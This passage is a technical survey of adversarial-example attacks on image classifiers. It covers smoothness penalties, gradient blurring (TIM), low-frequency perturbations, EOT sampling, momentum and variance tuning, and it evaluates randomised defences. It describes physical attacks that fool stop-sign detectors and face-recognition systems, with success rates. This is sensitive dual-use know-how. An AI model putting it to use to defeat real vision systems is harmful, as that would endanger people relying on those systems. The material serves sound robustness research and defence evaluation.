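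The rule was tested on seven new ImageNet surrogates, with its settings fixed and its predictions recorded before any attacks were run. It correctly predicted whether the transformation would help or hurt for all seven. The five ordinary surrogates gained between 9.8 and 23.3 points from the transformation. The two robust ones lost 2.2 and 0.8 points, though the smaller loss may be chance. Ignoring the rule therefore lost far less than 10.3 points on these newer models.

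The rule did worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, where there was little effect to predict, it was right for only three of seven surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls within the range of values for ordinary models. The rule also wrongly leaves the transformation on for the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. On two ordinary surrogates, deciding separately for each image scored 6 to 7 points lower than leaving the transformation on, so Jiang and Chen recommend one decision per surrogate.

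The rule "off if adversarially trained" was right as often as the LGC rule, in 21 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Measuring LGC might help with a downloaded model whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen did not test that case. Someone evaluating their own defence needs neither rule, because they can run the attack both ways and report the higher success rate.

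## Penalising roughness and smoothing the gradient

Blurring, compression and distance mostly destroy fine detail, so a perturbation in which neighbouring pixels change together should survive them better than one that flips sign from pixel to pixel. An attacker can make a perturbation smoother by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation (TV), or by blurring the gradient before each step. Both methods have helped against some defences and cameras. There is much weaker evidence that they help examples transfer between ordinary models, and in several tests they made transfer worse.

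### Two forms of total variation

For one colour channel, with $i$ counting rows and $j$ counting columns, the absolute-difference form is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|,$$

and the square-root form is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2}.$$

The sum omits the terms for missing neighbours at the image's bottom and right borders. For a colour image, the attacker adds up the penalties for each channel. The two forms differ mainly on slanted edges. The first penalises a diagonal edge about 40% more than a horizontal or vertical one of the same length, while the second penalises them roughly equally.

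Here are two perturbations of a 4×4 image, a checkerboard and a left-right split:

$$\epsilon\begin{pmatrix}+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\\+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\end{pmatrix}\qquad\epsilon\begin{pmatrix}+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\end{pmatrix}$$

The grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. In the checkerboard every pair differs by $2\epsilon$, and in the split only the four pairs across the middle do.

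| | Checkerboard | Left-right split |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ size | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| $L_2$ size | $4\epsilon$ | $4\epsilon$ |
| TV, absolute differences | $48\epsilon$ | $8\epsilon$ |
| TV, square root | $37.5\epsilon$ | $8\epsilon$ |
| After averaging each 2×2 block | 0 everywhere | $+\epsilon$ left, $-\epsilon$ right |

The last row shows roughly what a camera records when it is too far away to resolve single pixels. Wherever the 2×2 blocks fall on the checkerboard, each contains two positive and two negative values and averages to zero. The split comes through intact here. If the blocks did not line up with it, those lying across the middle would average to zero and the rest would keep their value. Neither norm distinguishes the two patterns, so a size limit alone does not steer the optimiser towards the one that survives.

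### Choosing the weight

The penalty enters the objective with a weight $\lambda$. A targeted attack with chosen label $y'$ solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(f(x+\delta),y')+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta),$$

and an untargeted attack maximises the loss for the correct label minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$. An attacker who also uses EOT averages the first term over random transformations.

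The linear model with weights $(3,-1,2,-2)$, used earlier to illustrate EOT, also shows the effect of the penalty weight $\lambda$. The attacker now maximises the rise in the score minus $\lambda$ times the total variation of four pixels in a row.

| Weight | Best perturbation | Rise in score | TV | Rise after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$ | $8\epsilon$ | $6\epsilon$ | $-8\epsilon$ |
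| 0.5 to 2 | $\epsilon(1,1,1,-1)$ | $6\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $-4\epsilon$ |
| above 2 | $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$ | $2\epsilon$ | $0$ | $2\epsilon$ |

A small weight on the roughness penalty leaves the plain sign attack unchanged. A moderate weight removes two thirds of the roughness and reduces the gain by a quarter. A large weight produces a uniform brightening, which has no roughness and little effect on the model. The smoother patterns also lose less of their effect under the shift, although the objective does not include shifts.

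On a real network, too small a weight produces a speckled perturbation that fools the surrogate as a digital image but fails after printing or shrinking. With too large a weight, the perturbation becomes flat patches, and the surrogate classifies even the digital image correctly. A tester therefore needs the success rates before and after the transformation to tell the two faults apart. A weight also doesn't carry over from one set-up to another, because total variation is summed over all pixels while the loss is a single number. Doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the total variation of speckle but leaves the loss on much the same scale.

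### The gradient, and what goes wrong when neighbours are equal

For a pixel with four neighbours, the derivative of the absolute-difference form is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TV}}{\partial\delta_{i,j}}=\sum_{n}\mathrm{sign}(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_n),$$

where $n$ runs over the neighbours. This is the number of neighbours below the pixel's value minus the number above it. A pixel that sticks out above all four gets a derivative of 4 whether it sticks out by one level or by thirty.

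In an attack with sign steps, the penalty changes the direction of a pixel's step only where its gradient, multiplied by $\lambda$, outweighs the gradient of the loss. As $\lambda$ increases, the penalty therefore affects pixels that matter little to the surrogate first, and influential pixels only when $\lambda$ is high.

The absolute-difference form has no derivative where two neighbours are equal, because the slope of their term jumps from $-1$ to $+1$. The usual convention, $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, solves this by setting that term's gradient to zero. In the square-root form, the derivative has the root in its denominator, so a pixel equal to both of its neighbours produces zero divided by zero, and a direct implementation returns an invalid number that ruins the whole update. This happens at the first step of any attack that starts from the clean image, because $\delta=0$ makes all neighbours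 equal. A random start avoids the problem at that step, and a small constant under the root avoids it throughout.

The constant also helps prevent oscillation. Without it, the penalty's pull does not weaken as two pixels approach the same value, so a step of fixed size carries them past equality, and which pixel has the higher value can keep alternating. The constant makes the penalty behave like a squared difference near zero, so the pull fades as the values meet.

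### From reconstructed photographs to printed glasses

The penalty came to adversarial examples from work on image reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover a photograph from the numbers that a network computes from it. Many different images yield nearly the same numbers, so they used total variation to favour images made of even patches. They observed that the adversarial examples known at the time depended on "high-pass structured noise", fine, rapidly alternating patterns that natural images hardly ever contain. The same penalty will also keep this noise out of an attack.

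They raised the square root to a power $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the ordinary form, isolated spikes appeared in the reconstructions. This form penalises only the total change between two points, so one jump of $2\epsilon$ gets the same penalty as two jumps of $\epsilon$. With $\beta=2$, the single jump gets a penalty of $4\epsilon^2$ and the two smaller jumps together get $2\epsilon^2$, so gradual change is penalised less. This removed the spikes but washed out the image. The follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), found that $\beta=1.5$ also removes them, again with more blur than $\beta=1$. The printed attacks described below all keep $\beta=1$, which allows sharp-edged patches like the left-right split.

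To choose the penalty's weight, Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled the loss to lie roughly between 0 and 1, then divided the weight by the number of pixels and by a typical difference between neighbouring pixels. They suggested about 1% of the brightness range for that difference. They treated the result as a starting point and compared weights of 0.5, 5 and 50.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues adopted the penalty in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), printing patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition models misidentify the wearer. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) list this attack as the earliest of the main physical attacks they survey. According to Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, the attack used the square-root form of the penalty because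 printers and cameras reproduce abrupt changes between pixels poorly.

Later work often repeats this reasoning without testing it. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) disguised perturbations as stains or natural textures and included a smoothness penalty. Removing the penalty changed the images' appearance only slightly. They still recommend it for printed attacks, citing Sharif and colleagues, but did not measure its effect on how often those attacks succeed.

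### Stop signs and object detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended their earlier attack on sign classifiers to detectors, which find and label every object in a scene. The earlier attack kept the perturbation small by penalising its $L_p$ norm. In initial experiments this penalty gave very pixelated perturbations, and success fell as the camera moved away. They replaced it with the absolute-difference form of total variation, which gave smoother perturbations that worked from farther away. The 4×4 example suggests why, since neither norm in it discourages the checkerboard.

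Their full objective combined the TV penalty with a penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce. Its attack term was the highest probability that the YOLO v2 detector gave to a stop sign anywhere in the scene, averaged over images in which they placed and rotated the sign at random. They printed the result either as a poster covering the whole sign or as two rectangular stickers, and filmed the sign while approaching from 30 feet. To measure transfer, they ran the same videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

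| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used to build the attack) | Indoors | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2 | 18.9 |

These figures show that the complete attack works, at least in short videos of 209 to 249 frames. They give little evidence about the effect of total variation, because Eykholt and colleagues also changed the loss and added random positions and rotations. They report no comparison between the TV penalty and the norm penalty beyond the remark about initial experiments.

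The transfer figures also need care because the detectors used different confidence thresholds. Faster R-CNN used its default of 80%, so a sign it recognised with 70% confidence counted as missed, whereas YOLO v2 discarded only boxes scoring below 10%. The tables have no row for an unaltered sign, so readers can't tell how many of the missed outdoor frames the perturbation caused.

### Faces, with and without the penalty

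Singh and colleagues compared printed attacks with and without a smoothness penalty. The attacker alters a photograph within an eyeglass-shaped region, prints it and submits it as an identity photo, so that the system later accepts someone else's face as a match. They combined four attack algorithms with four ways of improving transfer and five treatments of the perturbation. For each of the 80 combinations, they built 100 digital examples and printed 10 of them. They photographed the prints at two brightness levels and two colour temperatures while moving the camera through an arc of about 45 degrees, which left about 20 usable photographs per print.

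They also proposed a new penalty. Ordinary total variation restrains every pixel from the first step, which they blamed for weaker attacks. The new penalty counts the difference between neighbouring pixels only when both have moved beyond a threshold from their starting values. It therefore leaves early changes unrestrained and allows a sharp border between a strongly changed patch and its surroundings.

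The table gives the percentage of successful digital examples that still worked after printing. Its columns are the four attack algorithms, which Singh and colleagues label A1 to A4.

| Treatment | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Mean | Average TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary TV | 25.0 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 |
| Threshold penalty | 32.0 | 43.2 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 39.1 | 20.9 |
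| Ordinary TV, plus faint noise on the rest of the face | 70.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 20.3 |
| Threshold penalty, plus faint noise | 83.0 | 89.0 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 22.8 |

Ordinary TV halved the roughness but raised survival by only about 5 points on average, and by a point or less for A1 and A2. The threshold penalty did better than ordinary TV on three of the four algorithms. It did 5.7 points worse on A3, although Singh and colleagues write that their penalty remained better. With so few printed examples, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

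Adding faint noise to the rest of the face more than doubled survival but barely changed total variation. In this experiment, how much of the image the attacker could alter mattered far more than smoothness.

The table also omits examples that the penalty causes to fail before printing, because it includes only those that had already succeeded digitally. On face models not used to build the examples, the threshold penalty had 1.80 times the digital success of no penalty and 2.88 times that of ordinary TV, so ordinary TV had only about 63% of the digital success of no penalty. Adjusting for its better survival in print (35.5% against 30.4%) gives about 73% as many working prints on unseen models as with no penalty. This estimate is rough, since the table does not separate seen from unseen models, but it suggests that the standard penalty can lose more examples digitally than it saves in printing.

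### Blurring the gradient

The Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) leaves the objective free of penalties and smooths the update. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, a later paper by the lead author of the momentum attack, began with an average over shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,L\big(f(T_{ij}(x+\delta)),y\big),$$

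where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ and $j$ pixels and $w_{ij}$ gives small shifts more weight. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, this needs 225 gradients per step. TIM gets by with one. The derivation has three steps.

1. The gradient of each term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same shift.
2. Assume that the gradient at the shifted image is about equal to the gradient at the unshifted one.
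3. The sum then consists of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is the same as convolving that gradient with a kernel $W$ made of the weights.

The update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\},\qquad W_{ij}\propto e^{-(i^2+j^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

Convolving the gradient with this Gaussian kernel replaces each entry with a weighted average of nearby entries. Checkerboard patterns nearly cancel out, while broad patches of one sign remain. The sign function then turns each patch into a block of pixels whose values all change in the same direction.

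The second step is weakly supported. Dong and colleagues defend it by noting that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it lies, and they checked that the average loss of four networks changes smoothly under shifts of up to ten pixels. But a stable loss does not make the gradients equal. If a network ignored position completely, its gradient would shift with the image. Shifting it back would give the original gradient every time, so averaging would not blur it at all.

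The assumption holds exactly for a linear model, whose gradient is the same at every input, so in the four-pixel example a suitable blur gives exactly the averaged gradient that EOT used. Real networks lie somewhere between these cases. It seems safer to regard TIM as a blur that works in practice than as an efficient way to compute the average over shifts.

Blurring the gradient did work against the defences of its time. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it raised the momentum attack's average success rate on eight defended models from 14.5% to 29.5%. The rate rose from 6.9% to 25.7% against the image-cleaning defence HGD, and from 19.4% to 34.9% against a defence that minimises the total variation of its input. The gain against JPEG compression was smaller, from 20.3% to 28.2%.

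TIM achieved an average success rate of 82% when it was combined with DIM's resizing and padding and used four surrogate models at once, compared with 62% for DIM alone. Almost none of that increase came from better results against JPEG compression, because DIM already beat it 82.5% of the time.

The shape of the kernel also affects the success rate. On one surrogate, TIM with DIM averaged 41% success with a Gaussian kernel, 40% with weights that fall off linearly and 30% with equal weights. Success levelled off once the kernel reached 15 × 15 pixels.

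Dong and colleagues explain the gains by the image regions that models use to make predictions. Their maps of these regions were similar across ordinary models but different for defended ones, so they expected a perturbation less tied to exact positions to work against both. By the same reasoning, they used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel against ordinary models, where the blurred attacks beat the unblurred ones in most cases.

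Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows a trade-off. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of two attacks that both use momentum and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | Momentum alone | TIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 46.9 | −6.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 38.9 | +1.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 15.3 | +0.8 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 16.5 | −6.0 |
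| Visformer | 26.2 | 23.2 | −3.0 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 19.0 | −9.1 |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.6 | 41.7 | +1.1 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 25.4 | +7.5 |
| RS | 27.4 | 32.5 | +5.1 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 56.6 | −1.9 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 32.3 | +19.0 |

Blurring adds 6 points across the five defences, most of them from the diffusion-based DiffPure, but subtracts 3 across the seven unseen ordinary models, so the overall averages are nearly equal, at 38.3% and 38.8%. The patch-wise attack PI-FGSM likewise gained most on DiffPure and lost most on Swin. Part of blurring's loss on ordinary models may come from the kernel size, if the benchmark used the 15 × 15 kernel that Dong and colleagues chose for attacking defended models.

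### Low frequencies and transfer

A smooth perturbation might do better because smooth patterns are special, or merely because any restriction keeps the optimiser from overfitting the surrogate. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated these explanations. (Sharma had already won an attack competition in 2018 by applying a Gaussian filter to the gradient.)

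They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). During the attack they removed some of these waves from the perturbation and included the removal step when computing the gradient. One version kept only the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, or 18.3%. Others kept a middle band, a random selection, or everything except the lowest frequencies.

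Of all the restricted attacks, the low-frequency version had the highest success in every setting. The high-frequency version did worse even though it kept over four times as many waves at this setting. This suggests that the benefit does not come from restriction alone.

Low-frequency perturbations beat an unrestricted momentum attack on some victim models but not on others. Sharma and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

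- Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model and four leading defences from a 2017 competition, each placed in front of that model, untargeted low-frequency examples transferred much better than unrestricted ones. The defences gave almost no protection beyond that of the model behind them.
- Between ordinary models, the restriction did not improve transfer. When the attacker had full access to the ordinary victim, it made the attack weaker.
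- Targeted attacks on unseen defended models failed with or without it.

The low-frequency attack did about equally well on the ordinary and the adversarially trained model, whereas the unrestricted attack did much better on the ordinary one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences' apparent robustness depended on attackers using fine patterns. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) supports this with a different kind of attack, which queries the victim model repeatedly. Against defences that transform the image, searching with low-frequency noise usually found an inconspicuous perturbation, while searching with ordinary noise consistently failed to.

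This explanation fits the benchmark better than the one based on which image regions models rely on. TIM gains most on DiffPure and HGD, which presumably remove fine patterns most easily. It adds only 1.1 points on the adversarially trained model, so this newer model may not share whatever weakness to smooth patterns the 2017 model had. Sharma and colleagues also found no such weakness in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They attribute this to the image size, since 32 × 32 pixels allow few frequencies, but a difference in training could also explain it.

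The 7 × 7 results of Dong and colleagues are essentially the only evidence that smoothness improves transfer between ordinary models. The evidence against it is the losses on Swin, PiT and MobileNet-v2, the frequency experiments, and the drop in digital transfer that Singh and colleagues measured with ordinary TV. There is good reason to include a smooth attack when testing a defence, but little reason to expect a gain from one against an undefended model of unknown design.

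Smoothness also affects how visible a perturbation is. Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were clearly perceptible at 16/255, while unrestricted ones of the same $L_\infty$ size were not. Broad patches of colour are evidently easier to see than fine speckle, and they also survive blurring better. When a smooth attack outperforms a non-smooth one on defended models at the same limit of 16/255, its perturbation may also be more visible, a difference that the $L_\infty$ limit doesn't measure.

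## Steadying the optimisation when gradients are noisy

An attack that averages over random transformations can usually only estimate its gradient. If the estimate is mostly noise, the attack stalls and a weak defence looks strong. An attacker can reduce the noise by drawing more samples or by combining gradients from successive steps and nearby points. Against one randomised defence, a steadier attack lowered the measured accuracy from 70.8% to 6.3%.

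### How many samples give the right sign

In the four-pixel example, the gradient is $(3,-1,2,-2)$ for the unshifted image and $(-1,2,-2,3)$ for the shifted one, and EOT needs their average, $(1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$. An attacker who draws one position per step uses the sign of only one of these gradients. Their signs differ at every pixel, so each pixel moves up half the time and down half the time, and the attack makes no progress on average. With two draws per step, the attacker gets both positions half the time, and the first pixel then moves in the right direction in 75% of steps.

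In general, if a pixel's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ across random transformations, the variances of $K$ independent samples add up, and dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\Big)=\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The standard deviation falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving the noise takes four times as many gradients.

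Suppose a pixel's gradient is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table is the share of steps in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction.

| Samples per step | Standard deviation of the estimate | Sign is right | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 68% |
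| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

At first, ten times the computation gives about three times the progress. A pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.5 and the same noise needs far fewer samples, since ten give the right sign 94% of the time. A noisy attack therefore finds the right direction for the most influential pixels first and moves the rest almost at random.

The $1/K$ rule requires independent samples. When Athalye and colleagues reused rendered views to save time, successive steps shared much of the same noise.

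### Sample count in the DRIFT defence

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, measured how the sample count affects their own randomised defence, which passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which should make an average over a few draws especially unreliable. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of the defended vision transformer ViT-B/16 under PGD with EOT.

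| Budget | 5 samples per step | 10 samples | 20 samples | Drop from 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 13.8 |
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 19.1 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 | 19.0 |

At the two larger budgets, going from 10 to 20 samples still lowers accuracy by about 6 points, so even the figures in the last column probably overstate the defence's robustness. They state that their adaptive attack uses only five samples per step. In their main comparison, at a budget of 4/255, they report 56.7% accuracy for this model under EOT, which is close to the five-sample figure and 18 points above the twenty-sample one.

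If the choice of filter is the only randomness, as their description suggests, an attacker doesn't need to sample. Computing the gradient once through each of the four filters gives the exact average and takes less computation than five random draws. Five draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time, and twenty draws about 1% of the time. When the list of possible transformations is short, an attacker should compute the gradient through every one instead of sampling.

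### Momentum

Gradients from earlier steps are a free source of extra samples. MI-FGSM, the momentum attack from the benchmark, keeps a running total $g$ of them:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Each step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
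2. Divide it by its $L_1$ norm, so that a step with large gradients doesn't outweigh the others.
3. Multiply the old total by the decay factor $\mu$ and add the new gradient.
4. Take a sign step along the total.

With $\mu=0$ this is I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues, who introduced the attack, tried decay factors from 0 to 2 and found that examples transferred best near 1, where $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. The method still needs one gradient per step, and its only extra requirement is memory for one array the size of the image.

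In the four-pixel example, suppose the image alternates between the two positions. The first pixel's gradients are 3, −1, 3, −1, and plain sign steps move it up and down in turn. With momentum, it moves up every time because the running total of its gradients never falls below 2. The fourth pixel's gradients are −2, 3, −2, 3. Their average is smaller relative to their swings, so with momentum the pixel moves up consistently only from the sixth step.

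For the pixel with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, taking one sample per step accumulates ten samples by the tenth step. The sign is then right about 62% of the time, the same as with ten samples per step, for a tenth of the computation. This assumes the true gradient stays about the same as the image changes, which becomes less plausible as the attack goes on.

Momentum also helps deterministic attacks. A deep network's gradient can change a lot between neighbouring points, so the gradient at one point is like a single noisy sample. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8% on Inception-v4 and from 16.2% to 35.6% on ResNet-152. The attack fooled the surrogate every time, with or without momentum. Momentum also made successive perturbations point in more similar directions.

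Steadier directions also give the perturbation a larger $L_2$ length, as Dong and colleagues note, because a pixel that keeps moving the same way ends up farther from its original value. Chen and colleagues' measurements of perturbation size suggest that this extra length accounts for a good part of the gain.

### Variance tuning

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) adds samples from the neighbourhood of the current image. The method, VMI-FGSM, computes how the average gradient around a point differs from the gradient at the point, and uses the difference to correct the next step. The paper calls this difference the "gradient variance", but it is a vector with one entry per pixel value, not a variance in the statistical sense. Writing it as $v$, with $N$ small random offsets $r_i$, the formulas are

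$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y)+v_t}{\|\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y)+v_t\|_1},$$

$$v_{t+1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_xL(f(x_t+r_i),y)-\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y).$$

The procedure at each step is this.

1. Compute the gradient at $x_t$ and add the correction $v_t$ from the previous step, which is zero at the start.
2. Normalise the result, add it to the momentum total and take a sign step, as in MI-FGSM.
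3. Draw $N$ random points around $x_t$ and average their gradients.
4. Subtract the gradient at $x_t$ to get the correction for the next step.

Wang and colleagues write the formula with the correction taken at the current point instead of the previous one. The gradient at $x_t$ then cancels, and the update uses the neighbourhood average. With either version, the attack favours directions that raise the loss across a small region, so it is related to methods that seek flat maxima.

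Each step needs $N+1$ gradients, so a ten-step attack with $N=20$ needs 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The table gives the benchmark success rates of the three attacks in per cent. The overall average again includes the surrogate.

| Attack | Overall average | Unseen ordinary models | Defences | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 19.6 | 24.6 | 1 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 1 |
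| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 54.6 | 40.8 | $N+1$ |

Momentum adds 10.6 points to the overall average with almost no extra computation. Variance tuning adds another 14.4 points but multiplies the computation required. It raises the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%, but adds only 1.3 points on the adversarially trained model.

It is less clear whether those extra gradients are worth computing, since DIM, with one gradient per step, averages only 3 points less. Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories this way because an attacker can combine them. *Variance Tuning* combines its method with DIM, TIM and SIM, uses several surrogates at once, and reports an average success rate of at least 90.1% on nine defences.

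### A randomised defence that lost most of its accuracy

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how much noisy gradients had inflated the measured robustness of a family of defences. These defences apply a random sequence of transformations to several copies of the image, classify each copy and average the predicted probabilities. The transformations came from a pool of 33 kinds, including blur, noise, colour changes, compression and cropping. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned the defence's settings by automated search so that they would attack the strongest version they could find. They used 1,000 test images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 1,000 from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

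To measure the noise, they computed the gradient for $n$ separate draws and kept only the signs, $s_1,\dots,s_n$. With $\bar s$ as their mean and $d$ as the number of pixel values, the spread is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|s_i-\bar s\|_2^2.$$

They also measured the cosine between each draw and the mean, and the share of signs on which the two agree. All three measures gave similar results.

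Because every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, the spread would be 0 if all draws agreed and about 1 if every sign were a coin toss. The ordinary EOT attack had a spread of 0.97, which means that if all pixels were equally noisy, each draw would give the more common sign only about 59% of the time.

Three changes reduced the spread.

- **The loss.** Ordinary EOT averages the cross-entropy over the draws. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities, and maximised the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's.
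- **The backward pass.** A ResNet is a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. The skip gradient method (SGM) halves the gradient that passes through the corrections, so more of it comes from the direct path.
- **The order of transformations.** Using the same kinds of transformation in the same order for all draws within a step lowered the spread from 0.97 to 0.94. This change alone reduced the accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

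The third result doesn't fit the simple idea that less noise makes a better attack. The spread was measured between draws within one step, but the order still changes between steps. Ten draws that share an order average out less of that variation than ten independent draws, so the averaged gradient should vary more from step to step. The attack may have improved because every order now gets a sign step of the same size, whereas when gradients from different orders are averaged, the largest ones dominate.

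To reduce the effect of the remaining noise, one attack replaces the plain sign step with AggMo, an optimiser that keeps several momentum totals with different decay factors and moves along their average. Here AggMo adds up the signs of successive gradients but doesn't take the sign of the total, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. MI-FGSM still moves such a pixel by a full step.

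On Imagenette, the defence's accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, 70.8% under ordinary EOT and 6.3% under the complete new attack. It was 51% with the new loss and SGM but no momentum, and 23% with AggMo but the old loss. AggMo thus lowered accuracy more than the new loss and SGM, which reduced the spread of the gradients. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 33.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 29.9% under the new attack, so noise had been protecting the Imagenette defence far more.

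The next table shows how accuracy on Imagenette changed with the number of steps and samples before AggMo was introduced. The first three columns use ten samples per step, and the last three use 200 steps.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EOT | 82.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| New loss | 80.7 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 66.6 | 62.5 |
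| New loss and SGM | 80.1 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| New loss and MI-FGSM's momentum | 78.5 | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.1 |

With the new loss, quadrupling the number of samples lowers accuracy by about 8 points, and so does quadrupling the number of steps. Ordinary expectation over transformation (EOT) does not improve with more samples. The cross-entropy objective may be the reason, since more samples only give a better estimate of an average that puts little weight on the random draws where the attack still fails.

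MI-FGSM's momentum helps at 50 steps but hurts at 200 and 800. If the decay factor was the usual 1, the running total responds slowly to new gradients in a long attack, because after 200 steps the newest gradient is only one two-hundredth of the sum. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best decay factor varied across settings, so they switched to a mixture.

Averaging can't correct a gradient that has the same error every time. On a version of the defence that used only differentiable transformations, an attack with exact gradients lowered accuracy to 26.1%. Accuracy was 41.3% when the attack treated each transformation as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass, and 65.3% when it used gradients from small networks trained to imitate the transformations. All three attacks used EOT with 40 steps. The small networks couldn't reproduce operations such as cropping, which moves pixels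 farther than they can.

### Signs of an unstable attack

When an attack is working, its loss rises and then levels off. If the attack uses new random draws at every step, the recorded loss fluctuates even when the perturbation doesn't change, because some draws are easier than others. A tester can remove this effect by periodically evaluating the perturbation on one fixed set of draws. Guesmi and Shafique used shared draws in this way when comparing the loss at neighbouring points.

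If the loss still oscillates on the fixed set, either the gradient is too noisy or the step is too large. Sign steps don't shrink near a maximum, so they overshoot it even when the gradient is exact. Doubling the number of samples helps only with noise, so it is a way to tell the two causes apart. A smaller step can help with both.

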